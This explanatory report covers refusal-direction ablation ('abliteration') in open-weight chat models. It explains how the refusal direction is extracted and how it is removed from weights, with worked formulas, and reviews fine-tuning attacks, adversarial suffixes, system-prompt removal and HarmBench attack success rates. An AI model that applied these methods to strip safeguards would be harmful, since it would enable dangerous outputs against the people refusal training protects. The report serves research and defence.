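# Refusal-direction ablation and abliterated open-weight models

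## What is refusal in a chat model, and why can the holder of the weights remove it?

A chat model, which is a language model trained to hold a conversation, refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Companies train these models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud or weapons, among other things. Abliteration is a family of techniques that remove this behaviour by editing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The techniques apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. They grew out of a 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depended on one direction in each model's internal activations. By 2026, model hubs, the public sites where people upload and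 download models, held thousands of abliterated copies.

### How a text predictor learns to decline

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust its weights whenever it predicts badly. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because a list of questions is also plausible text.

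Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, continuing its training on a much smaller and more selective dataset. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. An early and influential example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its text predictor GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. Models also learn to refuse requests during post-training. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes legions of workers who teach models when and how to turn a request down. This training never works perfectly. Models still comply with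 some harmful requests, and users complain about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones.

A refusal of this kind is therefore the network's own learned tendency to answer certain requests with words such as "I can't help with that". No separate program enforces it. To measure how much of this tendency comes from post-training, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave 100 harmful prompts to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. The base model refused 21% of them, a version given only supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and the finished chat model refused 98%. Base models evidently have some tendency to refuse, but most of the behaviour comes from post-training.

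Factual knowledge changes much less. To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one internal vector with the one from its run on the true statement, and measured how far the output moved from "false" towards "true". A large shift marks a place that carries the fact. The resulting maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. In earlier work, Andrew Lee and colleagues found something similar for toxic language. Training a model to be less toxic left the components that produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass them. Scaling a small number of weights brought the old behaviour back.

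In this sense, refusal training changes what a model is disposed to say more than what it knows. The evidence supports the narrow claim that teaching a model to refuse a question does not erase the answer. Du and colleagues tested simple true-or-false statements on fairly small models, and they also found that post-training adds new representations of facts alongside the old ones. Developers now use post-training to improve mathematics and coding too, so post-training as a whole can add abilities.

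### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. If x is the vector that enters a layer, attention turns it into y = x + Attn(x), and the layer passes on y + MLP(y).

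Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless another component cancels it. The vector's value for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it will be a refusal, and the model computes them from activations, as it does every other token.

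An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, usually written r̂. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so the more an activation points along the direction for positive sentiment, for example, the more strongly that concept is present. Arditi and colleagues cite work reporting directions for truth, humour, sentiment and language, among others.

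Projection measures how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. In two dimensions, an activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting twice the direction, or (1.2, 1.6), removes that component and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. For an activation x and a unit-length direction r̂, the operation is x − r̂(r̂ᵀx). Most of what follows about abliteration depends on this operation.

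Du and colleagues, for example, tested a direction for truth in both base and chat models. They calculated it as the difference between the average activations for true statements and the average for false ones. A classifier built this way from the base model's activations sorted the chat model's activations for statements about cities with 96% accuracy, slightly better than one built from the chat model's own activations. Adding the direction to the activations for a false statement also pushed the model towards calling it true, so the direction helps produce the answer.

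In the same experiments, by contrast, the base model's refusal direction bore little resemblance to the chat model's. Deleting the chat model's direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while deleting the base model's direction from it left them at 95%. Post-training seems to preserve the model's representation of truth but create, or at least move, what controls refusal. Researchers disagree about whether that is really a single direction.

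### Served models and downloaded weights

Most people use chat models that run on a company's own servers, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the model and receive text back. The weights never leave the company, so the developer has safeguards besides refusal training. It can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous one (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

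All of these safeguards can fail. Bengio and colleagues note that one public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But an attacker who gets past a hosted model's refusals still has to get past the filters, and the developer may notice and respond.

Someone who has downloaded the weights faces none of these outer layers. A filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules don't work either, because the developer has already given access away. The model runs on the user's own machine, offline if need be, and the developer does not see the requests. The remaining protections are in the weights. They include the refusal training and any gaps in knowledge that the developer created by keeping material out of the training data. These gaps are harder to undo, because removing refusal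 does not supply facts the model never learned. Casper and colleagues interpret the current evidence as showing that filtering out whole scientific domains gives fairly durable protection, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as refusal, does not.

The developer also cannot take a release back. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for which Casper and colleagues record over three million downloads a month. If the model had shown the same faults as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch. A model hub can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but a determined user will look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. There is little disagreement on this point, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*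 (2026) likewise treats the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

The benefits of open weights come from the same properties. A hospital or law firm can run a model without sending confidential data to a third party, and small developers can adapt one to a minority language. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals, which is how Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

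### Abliteration, jailbreaks and fine-tuning

The word "abliteration" is used in slightly different senses. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) uses it strictly, for extracting a refusal direction and projecting the weight matrices to be orthogonal (at right angles) to it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) also includes newer methods that search for a suitable edit without computing a direction. Both senses involve removing refusal by editing weights without conventional fine-tuning, and this report uses the word in that broader sense. An edit typically takes a single GPU and a few hundred prompts, some harmful and some harmless.

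A prompt jailbreak leaves the weights alone. The attacker words the request so that the model fails to refuse it, for example by putting it into cipher, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The trick may work today and fail after the next update, and it may work for one request and fail for another. An abliterated model needs no trick. Its user asks plainly, and the change persists in every copy of the file. (Arditi and colleagues call their weight edit a "white-box jailbreak", meaning one that requires access to the model's internals, so the literature does not always keep the terms apart.)

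Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the weights, and it removed refusals well before 2024. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what was then Meta's most capable open-weight model. They froze its weights and trained only a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), on synthetic pairs of harmful instructions and compliant responses. The training used one GPU and cost less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Its scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, each rose by 0.01, so removing refusals did not visibly reduce its ability, at least on those tests. The model also began to answer most requests that infringe copyright, although its fine-tuning data did not include that category.

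Other papers from the same month reported similar results. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues subverted models from five organisations using 100 malicious examples and one hour of GPU time. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken safety training, though to a lesser degree, so a user may damage it without intending to.

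Abliteration simplified the removal of refusals, which was already possible through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs a dataset of harmful answers for the model to imitate, and it needs gradient-based optimisation, the repeated small corrections by which networks learn. Abliteration in its original form needs only the requests, without answers, and edits the model by arithmetic instead of optimisation.

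### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers usually measure refusal by the refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that the model declines. The easiest way to identify refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count any match. Lermen and colleagues did this, then had a person read all 886 of the fine-tuned model's responses to catch refusals that the search had missed.

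Phrase matching cannot show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, and it agrees with human labels less closely than a good judge model (a language model that labels another model's replies) does. Studies differ in what they use judge models to label. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to decide whether a reply was safe, while Young used WildGuard to decide whether it was a refusal. Young cautions that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

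The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a classifier. The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 10, gives harmful answers to 60, and responds to the remaining 30 with evasions or gibberish. Its refusal rate is 10% and its attack success rate is 60%. Reporting only the refusal rate would make the edit look more effective than it was.

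Both rates also depend on the test. The unmodified Llama 2-Chat models refused almost all of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. When Lermen and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and ended each request with "Sure, here is", the same models refused only 35% to 55%. Because a refusal rate depends on the model, the set of requests and the way they are asked, figures from different studies are rarely comparable without checking all three.

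Neither rate measures the quality of the answers. Young cites an experiment in which projecting out a single vector raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

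## How was the refusal direction found?

In 2023 Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso tried to find the "refusal circuit" of a chat model, the components that turn a harmful request into a refusal. They found the rough outline of one in Llama 2, but it explained less than they had hoped. Their partial results led them to a simpler description of refusal in terms of one direction in the residual stream. In 2024 they and five colleagues tested that description on 13 models.

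### Steering before 2024

Researchers could already change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, a technique called steering. Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, applied it to refusal in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023). She used two other language models to generate questions, each with one answer that declines and one that complies, and made them multiple-choice. She then computed a refusal vector from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on the two kinds of answer. When she subtracted this vector in the middle layers, the model produced opinions and predictions that it normally withholds. It also generated a claim that it enjoyed eating cereal, so the vector evidently affected more than the refusal of harmful requests.

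In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues developed the method further. They averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, then added or subtracted the result at every token after the user's prompt. For refusal, this changed the model's choices in multiple-choice tests but did not get it to answer harmful requests in free text.

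### Six attention heads in Llama 2

Panickssery also mentored the project in which Arditi and Obeso looked for the circuit. They described the project in December 2023 in *Refusal mechanisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Their main tool was activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations, and copies one of them into a run on a second prompt. If the model then behaves as it did in the first run, that activation carries enough information to produce the behaviour.

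Arditi and Obeso used 32 requests that all began "Tell me how to make a". Half of them named a harmful object and half a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear, so little besides the object differed between the two sets. To score refusal without generating whole replies, they took the model's logit for "Sorry" as the next token and subtracted its logit for "Sure". (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

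Unsurprisingly, copying an early activation at the object's position changed which object the model was processing, and copying a late activation at the last position changed the output directly. They also found a strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn, even though this token has nothing to do with bombs or pies. Copying its activation from a harmful run made the model refuse a harmless request, and the refusal still addressed that request's topic. In one case, the model declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that such food could be harmful or encourage a bad diet.

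Arditi and Obeso traced most of this signal to attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens. Six heads in layers 5 to 10 contributed most. Copying only these heads' outputs produced a weak refusal, and doubling their contribution produced an explicit one. For each head, they then subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful prompts. The six resulting vectors were similar, so Arditi and Obeso averaged them into a single "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress refusal of harmful ones.

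A reader asked whether disabling the heads would also stop the model from refusing, and Arditi replied that it did not. He and Obeso had tried disabling the six heads on harmful prompts and, separately, replacing their outputs with those from harmless prompts. The model still refused strongly both times. The heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, and Arditi inferred that other pathways also lead to it. Subtracting the direction did stop the model from refusing, which suggested that the direction was the better thing to study.

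### From circuit to direction

Arditi and Obeso continued the work in the winter of 2023–24 at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, where Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised them. More patching added detail to their rough picture of a circuit but gave little insight. The group therefore switched from looking for important components to looking for important features, which are properties the model represents in its activations, regardless of which components compute them. Nanda later described the refusal direction as a "fallback idea" that Arditi had built from his partial results.

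Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on 27 April 2024. They proposed that many different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal. They reported that both predictions held in models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and that the erasure could be written permanently into the weights. In a footnote, they suggested that the search for a circuit had stalled because fine-tuning seems to adjust circuits that a model already has, so a behaviour acquired in fine-tuning may have no circuit of its own.

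A day later, after a discussion in the comments, the group added a section to the forum post that separates its own contribution from earlier work. Taking the difference between two averages was already a common way to find a concept's direction. Zou and colleagues had also added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B, which raised refusals of harmless prompts by eight percentage points. The group instead removed a single direction so that a model answers harmful requests in free text, and showed that this worked in every model family it tried. Nanda wrote in a later review that he often meets people who wrongly believe the work introduced steering vectors.

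In the post, the group also defends its decision to publish. Fine-tuning could already remove safety training cheaply, and anyone could download the base models behind these chat models, so the group saw no new risk. Nanda partly revises this view in his review. He had assumed that anyone who wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and he had underestimated the demand for something easier. He still thinks such models would have been available either way.

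Arditi and colleagues released the full paper on 17 June 2024 and presented it that year in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its method differs in a few details from the one in the earlier post, and the account below follows the paper.

### Extracting the vector

The method starts from two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on each request and records the activations at a given layer l and token position i. Let μ be the mean of these activations over the harmful requests and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector for that layer and position is

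r = μ − ν

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic or length, and leaves the systematic differences between the two sets in the vector r.

In a toy example with three dimensions instead of several thousand, the harmful mean might be (4, 1, 2) and the harmless mean (1, 1, −2). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its second entry is zero because the two means have the same second entry.

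Arditi and colleagues computed such a vector at every layer for each token after the user's request. These tokens are fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. In these models, a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the markers are the first positions where the model can have processed the whole request. The surprising signal in Llama 2 had also appeared at one of them.

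This procedure gives 160 candidate vectors for a model with 32 layers and five such markers, and the group needed to choose one. It tested each candidate on a separate set of validation requests in three ways. It removed the candidate while the model processed harmful requests and measured how far the tendency to refuse fell. It added the candidate while the model processed harmless requests and measured whether the tendency rose. It also checked how much removing the candidate changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. For this step, as in the Llama 2 experiments, the group measured the tendency to refuse by the probability that the first token would be a typical opening of a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot", instead of generating whole replies.

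The researchers chose the vector whose removal suppressed refusal most, considering only vectors that could also induce refusal and whose removal barely changed behaviour on harmless requests. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because a vector so close to the output might only encode the word "I". Removing such a vector would stop the model from writing "I" but would not show how the model comes to refuse.

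A proof by Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason to expect a simple difference of averages to work. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, she considered a researcher whose labels only roughly match the model's concept. The researcher might label requests "harmful", for example, while the model's concept is something closer to "illegal". Belrose assumed that the model computes its concept as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and that this sum predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. She proved that adding the difference-in-means vector then always moves the sum in the intended direction, and that this vector has the largest worst-case effect among all vectors of the same length. The proof explains why the method tolerates imperfect labels, but it doesn't identify the model's concept.

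### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation applies the subtraction described earlier to every activation while the model runs:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

In the toy example, the activation (5, 2, 1) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the direction by 3.8 gives (2.28, 0, 3.04), and subtracting this from the activation leaves (2.72, 2, −2.04), with the second entry unchanged. The new activation has no component along the direction, since 2.72 × 0.6 − 2.04 × 0.8 = 0.

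The harmful mean has a component of 4 along r̂ and the harmless mean has a component of −1. Ablation removes both components, and each mean becomes (1.6, 1, −1.2), so the model loses the average difference between harmful and harmless requests at that layer and position. Arditi and colleagues ablated the same r̂ at every layer and token, because otherwise a later part of the model could write the direction back into the residual stream.

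Activation addition does the opposite. It replaces x with

x′ = x + r

and uses the full difference vector, not the unit vector, because the length of r records how far apart the two means are. In the example, adding (3, 0, 4) to the harmless mean gives (4, 1, 2), which is exactly the harmful mean. The group made this change at all token positions but only at the layer from which the vector came.

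One could also try to suppress refusal by subtracting r. In the example, this would move a component of 4 to −1, where harmless requests normally lie, but it would also move a component of −1 to −6, far outside the usual range. Ablation sets both to zero. Arditi has suggested that some features, including refusal, behave like switches, and that turning them off by ablation makes more sense than steering in the negative direction.

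### The experiments on 13 models

The 13 models came from five families: four Qwen models from Alibaba, two Yi models from 01.AI, two Gemma models from Google, three Llama 2 models and two Llama 3 models. They ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For safety training, the developers fine-tuned some models on example answers and also optimised others against human preferences. A result common to all 13 is therefore unlikely to be due to one company's training method.

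For each model, the group used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute candidate vectors, and 32 of each to choose among them. It then tested removing the chosen vector on 100 new harmful requests from a public benchmark that covers ten categories, including fraud, disinformation, malware and privacy violations. It tested adding the vector on 100 new harmless requests. Testing on new requests matters because a vector could succeed on the original ones by fitting their peculiarities.

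The group scored replies to harmful requests in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that the judge model Llama Guard 2 classifies as safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals across the 13 models and made unsafe answers common. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

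Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Llama 3 model, but at least 14 of 100 replies neither refused in recognisable words nor gave content that the judge considered harmful.

Adding the direction instead made the models refuse requests that they normally answer. In one example from the forum post, Gemma 7B responded to a request for five books about machine learning by saying that providing such a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful". As with the pie, the model still identified the subject correctly but gave a nonsensical reason for refusing.

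### Why two interventions are better than a correlation

Finding that activations point along r̂ whenever a model refuses would not, on its own, have shown that the direction causes refusal. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, including vocabulary and subject, and a direction could track any of these. It might also be a by-product of refusal, in which case removing it would not stop the model from refusing.

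The two interventions rule out most such explanations because the experimenter changes the direction and leaves the request alone. Deleting the direction removed most refusals, which would not have happened if it were only a by-product. These models therefore need the direction in order to refuse, at least for requests like those in the test. Adding the direction to harmless requests shows that it is also enough to cause refusal, even when nothing in the text calls for it. The paper's title uses "mediated" to mean that a harmful request affects the reply through this direction.

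Each test also covers a weakness in the other. Damaging a model so badly that it produces gibberish would also stop it from refusing, but that wouldn't explain why adding the same vector makes the model refuse in fluent sentences. Conversely, a component can be enough to trigger refusal without being necessary for it, as Arditi and Obeso had already found with the six heads in Llama 2. If they had tested only whether the heads could induce refusal, they might have mistaken the heads for the whole mechanism.

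The addition test is stronger evidence in the forum post than in the paper because the group selected directions differently. For the post, the group chose each direction only for its ability to suppress refusal, so its ability to induce refusal was a separate prediction that could have failed. For the paper, the group considered only candidates that induced some refusal on the validation requests, so some success was to be expected in the later test, even though it used new requests. Together, the two versions make a stronger case than the paper alone.

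A successful edit can be misleading about where a model produces a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch examined an earlier claim that truthfulness depends on 16 attention heads. They searched for the best possible edit at those heads and found that it made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the entire model did. But edits at randomly chosen heads could work as well, so the result was not strong evidence for the claim. An optimiser with enough freedom can produce a behaviour from many places in a model, including places that the unedited model does not use for it.

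This objection is weaker against the refusal direction, which comes from subtracting one average from another rather than searching for the vector that changes the output most. The group could only choose from a limited list of candidates. The experiments show that one direction controls refusal, but they don't rule out that others could too, and later researchers have disputed the claim that refusal is a single direction for that reason.

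### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

If refusal depends on one direction, a successful jailbreak might work by suppressing that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They chose one adversarial suffix that got the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is a string of mostly meaningless text that an optimisation program finds and an attacker appends to a request.

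The group tested harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. In each case, it measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for the requests alone. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests. It stayed high with the random suffix, so extra text alone does not explain the drop.

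To find out how this happens, the group identified the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. When a harmful request is followed by a random suffix, these heads attend mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention shifts from the request to the suffix, so they pick up less of the request's harmfulness and contribute much less to the refusal direction.

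The explanation fits the ablation results well, since an attacker who suppresses the direction through the prompt gets a similar effect to the researchers' edits to activations. But it is based on one suffix and one small model, as the group acknowledges. Later, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective, which is some evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common inside the model.

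### What the direction means, and other limits

The refusal direction is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues point out that the vector may represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple human description. A model might refuse because it represents a request as dangerous, in which case deleting that representation would stop refusal just as effectively as deleting a representation of refusal itself.

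Some of their own evidence favours the first reading. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the corresponding base models and measured the activations along the chat models' refusal direction. The two kinds of request were already separate, although the base models had never had refusal training. This suggests that pre-training produces a representation related to harm and that fine-tuning connects it to refusal. Du and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they extracted a refusal direction from a base model, since deleting it from the chat model changed almost nothing. Both findings can be true, because a base model's activations may separate along the chat model's direction even if its own largest difference between harmful and harmless requests is in a different direction.

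Work on jailbreak suffixes, however, suggests that the refusal direction is not simply the model's perception of harm. Zou and colleagues found that their harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B still classified requests accurately after an attacker added a suffix, although the model refused less often. In Qwen 1.8B, a suffix suppressed the refusal direction. This evidence is weak because the two results come from different models and different suffixes, and they may not both hold in the same model.

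The group regards the paper as an existence proof that such a direction can be found, not as a study of the best way to find it. It says that the selection procedure relies on heuristics. A better procedure might yield a cleaner direction. The group also cautions that the result may not extend to models it did not test, especially larger ones, proprietary ones and those trained by other methods. It considers every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed, which makes it hard to be sure that an intervention removes only refusal.

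The original question about the circuit also remains partly open. The experiments intervene after the model has read the request and before it writes the reply. They do not explain how the earlier layers compute the direction from the words of a harmful request, or how the later layers turn it into a refusal.

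## How is the direction removed from the weights?

Directional ablation changes a model only while it runs. It requires control of the software running the model, which must subtract the component along the refusal direction for every token at every layer. Arditi found a way to put the same change into the weights, which he and his colleagues call weight orthogonalisation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the two methods as mathematically identical in effect but suited to different attackers, since one is a temporary intervention and the other a lasting change to the model. The edited model is an ordinary file of weights that runs as fast as the original in any program that can run the original. Its maker can share it with people who know nothing about activations.

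### The matrices that write to the residual stream

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Some matrices read the residual stream, taking its current value as input to a layer's computations. Others write to it, meaning the model adds their output to the stream. Weight orthogonalisation changes only the matrices that write to the stream.

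In a standard transformer, several matrices write to the residual stream. The embedding matrix supplies each token's starting vector. Some models also have a positional embedding matrix, which adds information about the token's place in the text. In every layer, the attention part and the MLP each have an output matrix. Some components also add a fixed vector, called a bias, and the edit removes the direction from it too.

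If W is one of these matrices and r̂ the refusal direction, the edit replaces W with

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

The edit applies the subtraction used in directional ablation to the columns of a weight matrix instead of to an activation. The matrix's output is a sum of its columns, weighted by the entries of the input. If no column has a component along r̂, no output can have one either.

In the toy example, the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose a matrix has the column (2, 1, 1). Its component along the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction, or (1.2, 0, 1.6), leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6). The new column adds nothing along the direction, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

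Now suppose the matrix has one other column, (1, 3, −2), whose component along the direction is −1. The edit changes it to (1.6, 3, −1.2). For the input (3, 1), the original matrix outputs three times the first column plus the second, which is (7, 6, 1). This vector has a component of 5 along the direction, and removing that component gives (4, 6, −3). The edited matrix outputs the same vector without a separate ablation step.

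The edit may change almost every number in a matrix, but it subtracts only multiples of r̂, which makes it a rank-one edit. If activations have 4,000 entries, the matrix's output stays the same in the 3,999 dimensions perpendicular to r̂. The edit doesn't change the matrices that read the stream, so a component may still compute internally that a request is harmful, but it can't pass this on along r̂.

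### Why the edit is equivalent to ablation

Let x be the activation just before a matrix W writes to the stream, and let t be the input to that matrix. After the write, the activation is x + Wt. Directional ablation then removes the component along r̂, which gives

(x + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

If the model has applied ablation after every earlier write, x has no component along r̂. The first bracket is then x, and the second is the edited matrix W′. The result is x + W′t, which is what the edited model computes without any intervention.

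The edited embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector with no component along r̂, and every layer after it adds an output with no component along r̂. The edited model therefore has the same activations as the ablated model at every step, apart from rounding errors. The results of ablation on 13 models, described in the previous section, also hold for models with edited weights.

The derivation works for any direction, including a random one, so experiments are needed to test whether deleting a particular direction stops the model from refusing. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) sets out two conditions the derivation depends on. The model must have a single residual stream to which components only add, and the edit must cover every matrix that writes to that stream.

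In practice, edits do not always meet these conditions. Young, for example, compared versions of several methods that leave the embedding matrix unchanged, so any component of the embeddings along r̂ stays in the stream. Newer architectures can also complicate the edit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, each with its own output matrix. Some recent models also replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams that mix at each layer, and the derivation then holds only if the mixing cannot reintroduce the direction.

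### Designs that normalise a block's output

A more common complication is normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a workable range. It divides a vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Many models normalise only the copy of the stream that a block (an attention part or an MLP) reads, which does not affect the derivation. But Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 also normalise each block's output before it enters the stream.

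Dividing a whole vector by one number keeps it at right angles to r̂, but multiplying its entries by different gains changes its direction, so it may no longer be at right angles. Suppose the edited column is (0.8, 1, −0.6) and the gains are 2, 1 and 1. Leaving the division aside, the stream receives (1.6, 1, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 1.6 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The edited matrix's output has no component along r̂, but the gains put some back, so in such a model the standard edit weakens the direction without deleting it.

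Young tested whether this matters by running one of the methods with a correction for the gains. The correction lowered refusals on all four models, by 3 to 20 percentage points. That fits the explanation, although Young did not measure how much of the direction still reached the stream. On two of the models, the corrected edit also considerably reduced general ability. An edit may therefore fail on a newer model partly because of the model's architecture, so the failure alone is not evidence that the developer trained refusal more robustly.

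### Requests without answers

Unlike fine-tuning, weight orthogonalisation needs neither harmful answers nor gradient-based training. The researcher computes r̂ from activations recorded before the model generates any text, then uses the formula to calculate the new matrices in one step. The edit only removes the direction that makes the model refuse, so the model answers using abilities it already had, whereas fine-tuning on harmful answers could also teach it something new.

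Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. Choosing the direction took about an hour for the largest models they tested. Lermen and colleagues had put the cost of fine-tuning a model of the same size at under $200. The method therefore saves little money for anyone with a serious purpose, and the effort it saves is probably more important.

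### The HarmBench comparison

To compare the edit with other jailbreaks, the group used HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own classifier for harmful answers. The group selected the 159 test requests that do not concern copyright or depend on additional context. These cover subjects including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs, disinformation and harassment. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, but the group also tested the edited models without it, because anyone who has the weights can remove it.

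The table gives the attack success rates for the models in the comparison.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

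With the default prompt, the edit worked about as well on Qwen 7B and 14B as GCG, an attack that optimises a separate adversarial suffix for each request. GCG succeeded on 79.5% of requests to the 7B model and 83.5% of requests to the 14B model. On the Llama-2 models, GCG did better than the edit, succeeding on 34.5% of requests to the 7B model and 36.0% of requests to the 70B model. Handwritten jailbreak prompts worked on 28.4% of requests to Qwen 7B and almost none to Llama-2 7B.

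The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 36 of the 159 requests with its default system prompt and to 127 without it. An obvious explanation is the prompt's wording, which includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's default prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

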